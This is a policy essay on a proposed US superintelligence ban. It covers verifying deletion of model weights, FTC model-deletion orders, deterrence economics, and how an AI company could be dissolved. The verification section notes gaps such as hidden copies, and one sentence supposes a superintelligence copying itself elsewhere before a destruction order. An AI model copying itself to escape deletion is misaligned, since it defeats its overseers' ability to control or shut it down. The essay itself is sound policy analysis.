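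It is harder to decide what to do with smaller models trained on a banned model's outputs. One trained for customer service may have none of the banned model's dangerous skills, and thousands of businesses could depend on models like it. Testing these models would be fairer than destroying them all. Destroying the banned model's training data and code would also be incomplete, because much of the data is public text that nobody can destroy and engineers may remember the most important part of the code.

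### How could anyone verify the deletion?

An inspector can verify that a particular device no longer holds the weights. The usual ways to erase them are to overwrite or shred the storage, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidelines for both. The guidelines also allow cryptographic erasure, which suits large files. The developer encrypts the weights from the beginning and keeps the key in secure hardware. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This works only if nobody has saved the key or an unencrypted copy, and the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while the model is running.

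An inspector who doesn't trust a device to report its own contents can still check that its memory has been erased. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for small devices. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for anything else. For a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the inspector would send 80 gigabytes. The inspector must know how much memory the device really has and make sure that the device can't store the data elsewhere in the meantime.

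None of this rules out a copy on a device the inspector has never seen. Storage and access logs would make a hidden copy less likely, because the inspector could check what happened to each recorded copy, but only if the developer had kept the logs since the start of training. Lifecycle monitoring would be valuable even if it never caught anyone, because it would list the copies before anyone had a reason to hide one.

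A superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere before anyone ordered the capability removed or the model destroyed, a problem no inspector has faced. This is a strong argument for acting when a model shows precursor characteristics, while its developers still control where it is copied.

### Model deletion at the Federal Trade Commission

American authorities have ordered companies to destroy models before. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete improperly obtained Facebook data and the algorithms derived from it. The FTC has issued similar orders repeatedly since then.

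The 2021 Everalbum case was the first to centre on facial recognition models. According to the FTC, the company, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop technology that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required it to delete former users' photos and, within 90 days, every model or algorithm it had developed with users' images. It also had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed the models. The company, by then called Paravision, said that its latest model no longer used the photos, so the loss was probably small.

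In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million, and had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest to what the US bill proposes, because it responded to how a system performed. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. The FTC barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

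Later orders applied the remedy to other kinds of data. In 2024 the security software company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million over its sale of customers' browsing histories, and to delete the products and algorithms its subsidiary had derived from them. In January 2025 the FTC completed an order against the location-data broker Gravy Analytics that covered products developed from people's past movements.

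These FTC cases show that a federal agency can require a company to give up a model, extend that requirement to third parties that have it, and set a deadline. They are less useful as a guide to verifying that no copies remain. The FTC relied mainly on sworn statements, which work well when an established company has more to lose from perjury than from deleting one product. A frontier model may have cost billions of dollars, and its weights fit on a portable drive, so a company would be far more tempted to keep a copy.

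The legal basis is different too. The FTC ordered deletion because companies had misused data or harmed consumers, and most of the orders were settlements. The department would order a model destroyed for what it could do, perhaps over the developer's objection and before the model had harmed anyone. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, and a developer would surely ask a court to suspend the order while it appealed. The department would need authority to secure the weights during the appeal, since it couldn't return a destroyed model if the developer won.

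### Weights that are already public

A destruction order can't eliminate every copy of a model once its weights are public. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on a public forum as a file-sharing download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but file-sharing networks have no central server, and people were soon running and modifying the models on their own computers.

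The department could order Hugging Face and similar sites to stop hosting a forbidden model. That would keep casual users away and make it harder for businesses to build on the model. But many of the copies would be abroad, and anyone who already had the files could keep using them offline, without filters, and undo the refusal training for a few dollars.

The possession ban that Reason describes would also make everyone who had downloaded such a model a potential offender, including people who had forgotten the file was on an old drive. A reintroduced bill could give them time to delete it without penalty, though nobody could check whether most of them had done so.

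Dangerous capabilities can therefore be removed from open models only before the weights are published. The department could require a developer to pass the retraining test before releasing any weights, and could require that the skill be harder to restore than in a model that stays on the developer's own servers. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss shows that a developer can carry out such a test before release. For models below the pause's threshold, the department would have to rely on the precursor ban to demand the test before the weights were released.

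## Why threaten dissolution and prison instead of fines?

An order to delete a model works only if the developer obeys it, and a developer that disobeyed might make a lot of money. Lawmakers usually deal with this temptation by fining companies. Fines are fairly quick to impose, and a court can refund one if it made a mistake. Sanders and Casar would instead threaten violators with corporate dissolution and up to 20 years in prison.

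### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. In the simplest version, a penalty deters when

p × L > G

where p is the probability of punishment, L is the loss it would cause, and G is the gain from the offence. If a driver can save $5 by not paying for parking and has a one in ten chance of getting a ticket, a fine of more than $50 should persuade her to pay.

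The same calculation can be done for a company about the size of OpenAI. Axios (2026), citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, put the company's revenue at close to $70 billion a year. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, said OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion from investors. Suppose a company with these figures expects to gain $100 billion by secretly training an advanced AI system during the pause. The $100 billion is an assumption, since nobody knows what such a system would be worth.

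A fine of 3% of revenue, the European maximum for most breaches by providers of general-purpose models, would cost the company $2.1 billion and leave it $97.9 billion ahead. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in S. 2938, comes to $365 million a year and would take about 274 years to cancel the $100 billion gain. Neither fine would deter the company, even if it were certain to be punished.

Dissolution would cost the owners up to $1.4 trillion, which is 14 times the $100 billion gain, so the threat deters once the chance of punishment exceeds about 7%. If the company also lost the gain when the authorities caught it, the threshold would fall to 6.7%.

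### What dissolution threatens

The threat of dissolution would be weaker after the ban took effect than today's valuations suggest. AI developers' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, and a ban would rule out some of those breakthroughs. The 7% figure assumes the company has $1.4 trillion to lose. If the ban cut its value to $400 billion, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 25% to deter the same offence.

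The threat of dissolution would be weaker still against a small company. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A start-up worth $20 million that hoped to make $1 billion from the model would come out ahead on average even with a 90% chance of dissolution. The 10% chance of making $1 billion would be worth $100 million, while the 90% chance of losing the $20 million company would be an expected loss of $18 million.

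Congress could try much larger fines, but a fine based on financial gain would not punish a developer that inspectors stopped in the middle of training, because the developer would not have earned anything yet. Federal law already allows a court to fine an offender up to twice the gain from a crime. Where there is a gain, that would deter anyone who thought the chance of punishment was above 50%.

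A fixed fine avoids that problem, but it might have to be larger than almost any company could pay. To deter a $100 billion gain when the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $1 trillion. It would probably bankrupt the company, which would have much the same effect as dissolution but with less control over what happened to the model, because creditors would want to sell the company's most valuable assets. If Congress wants a penalty that large, it might as well choose one designed to close a company safely.

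### Fines as prices

Ganglani's personal blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) makes a different argument against fines, which is that a company can write them off as a cost of doing business, whereas criminal liability treats the activity itself as unacceptable. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter drew a similar distinction between a price, which someone pays to do a permitted thing, and a sanction, which is a penalty for doing a forbidden one.

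People can mistake a fine for a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare.

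The day-care experiment suggests that a fine well below the gain from a violation can lead to more violations, because it can make the violation look like something a company may pay to do. A day-care centre is very different from an AI company, and a much larger fine would surely have made the parents punctual. The risk that companies will treat a fine as a fee matters little for a late safety report, where the public only loses some information for a while, but it matters a lot for a superintelligence, which the sponsors don't want anyone to build, however much they would pay.

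### Why prison as well?

Becker preferred fines wherever the offender could pay, because a fine moves money to the state, while prison costs money to run and takes the prisoner out of work. He saw more of a role for prison when offenders were too poor to pay. That applies here, because a fine large enough to deter the offence would exceed most companies' assets.

Shareholders' losses are also normally capped at the price of their shares, whatever damage the company did. A fund that owns small stakes in hundreds of companies may lose little if one is dissolved.

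The people who decide whether to break the law also have different interests from the owners. Suppose an executive holds $50 million in shares and would make another $500 million if an illegal project succeeded. If the authorities catch the company, she loses her shares and doesn't get the $500 million. She still gains on average from breaking the law unless the chance of punishment is above 91%, while the shareholders in the $1.4 trillion company lose on average once it passes 6.7%. At a 20% chance, the executive would therefore want to break the law even though the owners would want to obey it.

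A fine on the executive would help, but companies often promise to cover their managers' legal costs and buy insurance for them. Many policies exclude criminal fines and deliberate wrongdoing, but the company can find other ways to make up her loss. Nobody else can serve her prison sentence, and she can't escape it by selling her shares and leaving before anyone finds out, as she could with a dissolution.

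### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters much more than the length of the sentence. He found good evidence that visible policing in high-crime places reduces crime, and little evidence that making long sentences longer does. So offenders don't seem to follow Becker's formula, in which doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment.

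A study by the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary compared young people in Florida just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays, when adult courts take over and sentences become much harsher. If harsher sentences strongly deterred crime, offending should drop sharply at eighteen. It dropped only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance.

Part of the explanation may be that people care less about distant years. If someone discounts the future by 10% a year, a 20-year sentence feels only about 39% worse than a 10-year one, because the added years don't begin for a decade. Doubling the chance of capture, by contrast, doubles the expected punishment.

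Nagin's evidence comes mostly from street crime, often committed by young men acting on impulse. An executive planning a month-long training run has lawyers and time to think, so she may be closer to the calculating offender in Becker's model. The evidence on severity also mostly compares longer sentences with shorter ones. It shows much less about the difference between a fine and any prison time, which is probably what an executive would care about most.

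An experiment that Nagin also cites suggests that the threat of even a short jail stay can be powerful. In *The Miracle of the Cells*, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski (2008) randomly assigned people on probation in New Jersey who had fallen behind on court-ordered payments. Those threatened with jail paid considerably more than those on ordinary probation. These were people of modest means who owed a specific sum, so the result may not carry over to executives.

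Overall, this work supports having a prison term in the bill but gives little reason to set the maximum at 20 years. A sentence of two or three years that offenders are likely to receive might deter almost as well, and juries might be more willing to convict. The department might do more good by spending the extra cost of longer sentences on inspectors.

### What deters companies?

*What Works?* (2016), a meta-analysis by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of many earlier studies of offending by companies. It compared the effects of new laws, punishments, milder measures such as warnings, and regulatory policies such as inspections. Punishment alone had no consistent deterrent effect. Combining several measures reduced offending most clearly. Regular inspections also looked promising, especially when regulators cooperated with the industry or taught it how to comply.

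This lends some support to the US bill, which would combine inspection with punishment. It also suggests that the penalties would probably not make up for a small inspection budget.

The meta-analysis is a limited guide to an AI ban. Its studies vary in quality, and many can't separate the effect of a penalty from the effects of other changes at the same time. Much of the research concerns ordinary regulatory offences, such as pollution, where the gain from breaking the law is modest. Courts almost never dissolve large companies, so researchers have had little chance to measure whether the threat of dissolution works.

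### Punishment after a disaster

If a superintelligence disempowered humanity, there might be no court left to sentence anyone. Even after a smaller disaster, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus, sending an executive to prison would not reduce the number of deaths. Critics of punishment can therefore argue that the government should concentrate on preventing harm through permission requirements, inspections and physical limits.

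In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that penalties after the fact work poorly when the harm could exceed what the offender owns, or when the offender has a good chance of never facing a claim. Both conditions apply to advanced AI. Shavell also noted, in favour of such penalties, that companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does. AI developers do know their models best, but the department could reduce that advantage by testing the models.

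Becker's approach also allows for some crime, because preventing all of it would cost too much. That is reasonable for shoplifting. But suppose 20 developers could each build a superintelligence, and the law deterred them so well that each had only a 1% chance of trying in a given year. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one tried that year would still be 18%.

Supporters of the US bill can reasonably reply that most of its offences, including trying to evade the pause, occur well before a disaster. A developer could go to trial over a training run that inspectors stopped in its second week, long before the model could hurt anyone.

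This reply works only if the department finds the run in time. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in 29 days. If inspectors have a 30% chance of eventually discovering the run but only a 5% chance during those 29 days, a developer who expects the finished model to put it beyond punishment will count only the 5%, which is below the 7% needed to deter a $100 billion gain. Monitoring therefore lets the department stop a run and also makes the threat of punishment believable.

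Preventive controls also need penalties. The US bill would require approval before anyone deployed an advanced system, but a developer could ignore that requirement if breaking it carried no penalty. Controls can work without penalties only if they don't depend on the developer's cooperation, such as cutting its power or never selling it the chips.

S. 2938 leans further towards prior control in the longer term. It would give the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress, according to Congress.wiki's copy of the text. The plan must include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to LegiSletter. If the programme eventually led to nationalisation, the government would have less need to fine developers, but it would have to resist building a superintelligence itself.

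### When every violation carries the maximum

A penalty should rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that someone who has already broken the law still has something to lose by going further. The economist George Stigler called this incentive marginal deterrence in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). It is missing when the penalty for stealing one sheep is hanging, because the thief may as well steal the whole flock.

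Suppose a developer deliberately passes 10^25 operations during the pause, and the law makes dissolution automatic. Its owners then have nothing more to lose by continuing to 10^26 operations, hiding the weights or lying to inspectors, even though it would be far better for everyone else if the developer stopped.

Confession is even less attractive. If the developer stays silent and has a 10% chance of discovery, its expected loss is $140 billion. If it confesses, it is certain to lose the full $1.4 trillion. If the law instead limited the penalty for a prompt confession to 3% of revenue, the developer would do better to confess whenever its chance of discovery was above 0.15%. A fine that does not deter the offence can therefore still be very effective at encouraging confession.

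Severe penalties can also deter lawful work. Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and Ganglani imagines a company lawyer struggling to tell engineers what they may legally train. For the $1.4 trillion company, a lawful project worth $1 billion would not be worth starting if it carried more than a 0.07% risk of dissolution by mistake. These projects might include safety research, which can involve studying models close to the legal limit.

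Graded penalties would deal with much of this. The scale below is one possible version.

| Violation | Penalty for the company | Penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing report | Daily fine | None |
| Accidental breach of the compute threshold, promptly reported | Fine and deletion of the model | None |
| Deliberate training during the pause | Forfeiture and a bar on receiving an operating charter | Short prison term |
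| Hiding a run, or continuing after an order to stop | Dissolution | Longer prison term |
| Attempt to build a superintelligence | Dissolution | Up to 20 years in prison |

The US bill may already allow some of these gradations, because 20 years is the maximum prison term and Ganglani reads dissolution as a maximum too. But when the whole company is at stake, a developer deciding whether to confess needs to know the likely penalty in advance rather than hope that the judge will be reasonable.

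A daily fine can also grow. If it started at $1 million and doubled every day, the total would exceed the assumed gain after 17 days, reaching about $131 billion well before a 29-day training run ended. In 1988, a federal judge used a doubling fine against the city of Yonkers, New York, which was refusing to approve public housing it had agreed to build. The fine started at $100 a day, and the council gave in as it approached $1 million. However, a city is an easier target than a secret AI project because it can't move abroad or hide its council meetings.

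The best model for leniency is probably competition law. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company to report a cartel, a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices. The promise can also protect employees who cooperate. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) estimated that the policy reduced cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. He used a statistical model because undetected cartels can't be counted.

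Each member of a cartel worries that another will confess first. A developer that breaks the law alone has no such partner, but a secret training run still involves engineers, investors and perhaps a cloud company. The department could offer leniency to whichever of them came forward first.

Leniency would need conditions, or a developer could train a forbidden model, profit from it and then confess. The developer should have to report promptly, hand over the weights and give up any money it made, and it should get leniency only once. Congress will probably get a chance to write such rules, since TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, according to Reason, and that bill would need its own penalties.

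### Developers who expect to win everything

The worked example assumed a gain of $100 billion, but some people expect superintelligence to be worth far more. If the gain were $1 trillion, dissolution would deter the $1.4 trillion company only if the chance of punishment exceeded 71%. If the gain were above $1.4 trillion, even certain dissolution would not deter the company unless the authorities also took the gain away.

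Prison may not deter such a person either. Someone who thinks a superintelligence will cure ageing might accept the risk of 20 years in prison. Someone who thinks a rival is about to build a dangerous one might feel a duty to build one first. And a founder who expects to control the most powerful system in the world may doubt that any court could punish him afterwards.

No penalty will reliably deter a person with these beliefs, but he can't build a frontier model without engineers, chips, electricity and money. Most of the people he would depend on for these have more ordinary hopes. An engineer on a good salary would risk the same criminal record for a small share of the gain. Even at the leading developers, some staff doubt that the gamble is worth taking. In a statement supporting the US bill, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, a safety researcher at OpenAI said that superintelligence could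 go extremely right or extremely wrong.

Suppose a secret project needs 20 people, and the penalties are strong enough that each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. A founder would raise that chance by choosing people who shared his views, and he would need fewer people as AI took over more of the work.

The penalties should therefore reach suppliers who knowingly help, as well as investors, whom the bill's ban on funding would probably cover. To stop a committed group that already has its own money and chips, the department would have to rely on finding the site and switching it off.

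## What would it mean to dissolve an AI company?

A corporation is a legal person that a state creates when it accepts the founders' paperwork. It can own property, borrow money and sign contracts in its own name. Dissolution ends that legal person but doesn't switch off a data centre or delete a model, so someone has to take charge of both while the company closes.

OpenAI's main company, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are all Delaware corporations. Delaware law therefore governs how most of the leading American developers would end.

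### How Delaware ends a corporation

Most corporations that dissolve do so by choice. The board proposes it, the shareholders vote, and the company files a certificate with the state. Delaware voids the charter of any corporation that fails to pay its franchise tax for a year, but the company can usually revive the charter by paying what it owes.

Dissolution as a punishment is much rarer. Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. A judge decides without a jury. Courts have generally looked for serious and sustained wrongdoing, so one illegal training run might not be enough unless the company had hidden it or ignored an order to stop.

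Campaigners can't bring such a case themselves. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, activists urged Delaware's attorney general to seek revocation of the company's charter. He did not, and a competitor bought Massey the following year.

If the attorney general wins, the court can appoint a receiver to wind up the company. The receiver collects debts, sells property, settles lawsuits and pays creditors. The corporation continues to exist for at least three years for these purposes, but it can't carry on its old business.

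### Who gets paid

If the money covers every debt, the shareholders divide whatever is left. If it doesn't, the company will probably end up in federal bankruptcy court, which pays claims in roughly this order:

1. Lenders with a claim on particular property, up to the value of that property
2. The costs of the liquidation
3. Recent unpaid wages, up to $17,150 per employee, and then most taxes
4. Suppliers, customers and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to what the company owes them
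5. Fines and similar penalties
6. Shareholders

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, and an employee's shares rank last, with everyone else's.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash and $10 billion worth of chips. It owes $8 billion to a lender with a claim on the chips, $1 billion in liquidation costs, wages and taxes, and $40 billion to ordinary creditors. Its forbidden model is worth nothing to the receiver, who can't legally sell it. After paying the lender and the $1 billion in costs, wages and taxes, the receiver has $31 billion left, so ordinary creditors get about 78 cents on the dollar and shareholders get nothing.

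Forfeiture would leave creditors worse off, because forfeited property goes to the government instead of to them. If a court took the chips, subject to the lender's claim, and $10 billion of the cash, ordinary creditors would get about 48 cents on the dollar. A fine, by contrast, would be paid only after ordinary creditors had been paid in full.

Regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991 after a huge fraud. The bank forfeited about $550 million in American assets, and federal courts held that ordinary creditors had no claim to specific forfeited property. The Justice Department later chose to pass much of the money on to victims.

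### Who would order each sanction?

In the release that Orlando Advocate reprints, Sanders and Casar don't say which court or official would dissolve a company. The table shows who would most likely order each sanction, judging by existing law.

| Sanction | Who would order it | What the company would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the operating charter | The department, subject to appeal in federal court | Its legal existence and its other businesses |
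| Forfeiture | A federal district court | Property with no link to the offence |
| Dissolution | The Delaware Court of Chancery, or a federal court if Congress allowed it | Nothing, once the receiver had finished |

The operating charter could be more powerful than a licence. Reason refers to "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests a comparison with national banks. A national bank's federal charter both creates the bank and allows it to take deposits, so revoking the charter ends the bank. If AI charters worked the same way, the department could end a company without Delaware's help, which it couldn't do if the charters were only licences.

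Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a charter system modelled on bank regulation. Every AI company operating in the United States would need a public charter, which the government could revoke for particularly egregious acts, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. The bill also covers ordinary commercial conduct, such as using personal data to charge customers different prices. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, proposed in 2018, would have required all very large companies to hold a federal charter, which the government could revoke for repeated and egregious lawbreaking.

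The government can normally seek forfeiture of property either after a criminal conviction or by bringing a civil case against the property itself. In a civil case, it only has to show that the property was more likely than not linked to a crime.

The Constitution limits both routes when the forfeiture is a punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash he was taking out of the country. The Supreme Court ruled that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. A developer would surely cite this case if the government tried to take a $10 billion data centre over a training run that cost $14 million.

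If a company forfeited its intellectual property, the government would own its patents, copyrights and trade secrets, and could sue anyone who used them without permission. But the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights.

### Can Congress end a Delaware company?

Congress can't order Delaware's attorney general to sue. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not compel state officers to carry out a federal programme. The Court also protected state charters in *Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Cleary* (1935), when it stopped savings associations from using a federal law to convert into federal institutions against their state's wishes.

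But a state charter doesn't protect a company from federal law. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust order against the Northern Securities Company, a railway holding company with a valid New Jersey charter. In 1911 the Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, another New Jersey corporation.

The closest model for the US bill is the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 to fight organised crime. It lets federal courts order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise", including a corporation, provided they protect the rights of innocent people. Congress could give courts the same power over AI companies that broke the ban.

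A federal judge could then order a company to stop doing business, sell its property and file for dissolution in Delaware. The order should also forbid the owners to reverse the dissolution, because Delaware allows a company to reverse a voluntary one within three years.

A break-up would be much milder than dissolution. TechRadar reports that companies violating the US bill could be "broken up", while MeriTalk describes a permanent end to business. Standard Oil's break-up left 34 companies, several of which became giants, and its shareholders did very well. If a court broke up an AI developer in the same way, the resulting companies could keep building advanced models unless they also lost their operating charters.

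### Banks that kept their charters

Congress has already tried a corporate death penalty in banking. Under a 1992 law, if a national bank is convicted of money laundering, its supervisor, the Comptroller of the Currency, must hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. The Comptroller can decide not to revoke it, after considering whether senior executives knew of the crime, whether the bank cooperated, and how closure would affect the local community.

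State-chartered banks instead face federal proceedings to remove their deposit insurance, without which most could not keep their customers. Congress could similarly leave AI companies' state charters in place and take away the federal permission they need.

No large bank has lost its charter under the 1992 law, partly because prosecutors have avoided the convictions that would trigger it. In 2012 HSBC admitted failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its American bank, and it paid about $1.9 billion under an agreement that spared it a conviction. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that senior Justice Department officials, fearing damage to the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank.

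In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It paid about $3 billion in penalties, and the Comptroller of the Currency capped the assets of its American banks, but the bank kept its charter.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a conviction automatically led to dissolution, prosecutors might settle with a large developer rather than risk closing it. A compulsory hearing with a range of outcomes would give them less reason to settle. A useful intermediate penalty, modeled on an asset cap, would be a limit on the number of chips a developer may use.

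### Did convictions kill companies?

Prosecutors are cautious largely because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world until 2002. Its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that it audited and that collapsed in a huge fraud. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. Clients had begun leaving before the trial, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

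In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge's faulty instructions had allowed the jury to convict without proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, although people often call the ruling an acquittal. The government could have held another trial but chose not to, and by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

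Nobody ordered Andersen to dissolve. It lost the clients and the permission to audit on which its business depended.

Andersen's fate seems to have been unusual. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked at publicly traded companies that federal courts convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of its conviction. He concluded that prosecutors had exaggerated the danger and could safely charge more companies.

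Markoff's result has a selection problem, since prosecutors may have charged only the companies they expected to survive. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if a court closed a company on purpose. But it counters a common argument against criminal charges for AI developers, that a conviction by itself would destroy them. A convicted developer would probably survive unless it also lost its charter or its customers.

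### Two attempts in New York

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA) in August 2020, alleging that its leaders had spent millions of dollars of the group's money on themselves and their friends. The NRA, which has had a New York charter since 1871, filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would move there. A judge dismissed the bankruptcy case because the NRA had filed it to escape the lawsuit.

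In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claim to dissolve the NRA. He considered the allegations serious but thought they described harm to the NRA and its members, not the kind of public harm that could justify dissolution. Less drastic remedies were available, and dissolution might have affected the free speech of millions of members. The rest of the lawsuit continued, and in 2024 a jury found that the NRA's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, had cost the group $5.4 million. Cohen then barred him from holding a paid post there for ten years.

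Cohen's reasoning would support dissolving an AI developer that built a superintelligence much more strongly, because the danger would be to the public. A developer that slightly exceeded the compute threshold would have a good argument that a fine or a change of management was enough. Even the unsuccessful claim against the NRA took 19 months to resolve, while the 10,000-chip training run in the earlier example takes 29 days.

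New York had more success with the tobacco industry. In 1998 its attorney general, Dennis Vacco, went to court to close the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, and the Council for Tobacco Research. He accused them of claiming to serve the public while misleading it about smoking. That November the main cigarette makers signed a settlement with 46 states and agreed to dissolve both groups and a third, the Center for Indoor Air Research.

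The cigarette makers stayed in business. They gave up useful but replaceable organisations, and the settlement allowed them to form new trade associations under certain rules. Philip Morris soon started a research programme under a contractor run by the former head of the Center for Indoor Air Research. The case shows that states can close an organisation by agreement, but it is weak evidence that they could close a large and unwilling company.

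### Alphabet and a stand-alone laboratory

Suppose a court finds that two developers deliberately trained advanced AI systems during the pause. One is a stand-alone laboratory whose only business is AI. The other is Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Alphabet, which also owns Google Search, YouTube, Android and a large cloud business.

Dissolving a stand-alone AI laboratory would add little to the other sanctions. If the laboratory lost the right to develop advanced AI and forfeited its chips and code, it would have some older models to sell and perhaps a lot of debt, and its investors would probably close it themselves.

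The choice of sanction would matter much more for Alphabet, because it could survive the loss of its AI unit. The court would first have to decide which company to dissolve. Google DeepMind combines a team from Google with DeepMind Technologies Limited, an English company. An American court couldn't strike that company off the British register, though it could order Alphabet to close it.

Dissolving only the unit would be a fairly light punishment for Alphabet, which would keep its advertising revenue, its data centres and most of its engineers. If parent companies were never liable, a conglomerate could also do its riskiest training in a small subsidiary and lose only that subsidiary if inspectors found the run. Under *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a parent is not normally liable just because it owns a subsidiary that broke the law, but it can be if it took part in the violation itself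 or misused the subsidiary to evade the law.

Dissolving Alphabet would shock the economy. Billions of people use its products, hospitals and governments rely on its cloud services, and pension funds own its shares. A judge would be very reluctant to order it to dissolve. In September 2025, the judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search declined even to make it sell its Chrome browser.

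A better order would make Alphabet close the unit responsible for the run, forfeit the chips and code used in it, and stay out of advanced AI for a fixed period. The court could still dissolve Alphabet itself if its board had approved the run or defied the order. This would treat the two developers roughly equally, since both would lose their AI business.

The distinction between stand-alone laboratories and conglomerates is also not clear-cut. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, held about 26%. Dissolving OpenAI would cost both shareholders a fortune and reduce the charity's future grants.

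### Weights, chips and customers

A receiver normally sells everything the company owns for the best price. Selling a forbidden model would be dangerous, and the ban on possession that Reason reports would seem to make buying one illegal. Read literally, the ban would apply to the receiver too. The US bill would need an exception that let the receiver hold the weights securely until the department destroyed them.

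A receiver who couldn't sell the weights might want to abandon them. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a bankrupt company's trustee tried to abandon a site full of contaminated oil, and the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from an identified danger. The same principle should apply to a model that can help design a pathogen. Guarding the model would cost money that creditors would want for themselves, but Congress could make those costs the first claim on the company's cash.

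Lawful models are easier to deal with, because another developer could buy them and keep serving the customers. The receiver would have to check that a buyer wasn't acquiring a model only to restore the forbidden ability.

Chips pose the opposite problem, since they are legal and easy to sell. If a receiver sold 100,000 chips to the highest bidders, the buyers would have enough for ten threshold runs a month at the speed assumed earlier. The receiver should therefore sell them through the chip registry, if Congress created one, to buyers the department had approved. Rented chips would go back to the cloud company.

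Customers would need time to move. Bank regulators have a good method for this. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved its deposits into a temporary "bridge bank", which opened on Monday. Another bank bought most of the business two weeks later. Depositors kept their money, but shareholders lost their investment.

The department could similarly put a developer's lawful models into a bridge company and run them for, say, six months. Answering customers' questions takes a lot of chips and electricity, so this would cost far more than keeping a bank open for two weeks, but the customers would still be paying.

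The bridge company would also hold records of private conversations with millions of people. When the genetic testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, many of its 15 million customers worried about who would buy their data. A court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by the firm's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki.

### Could the staff start again?

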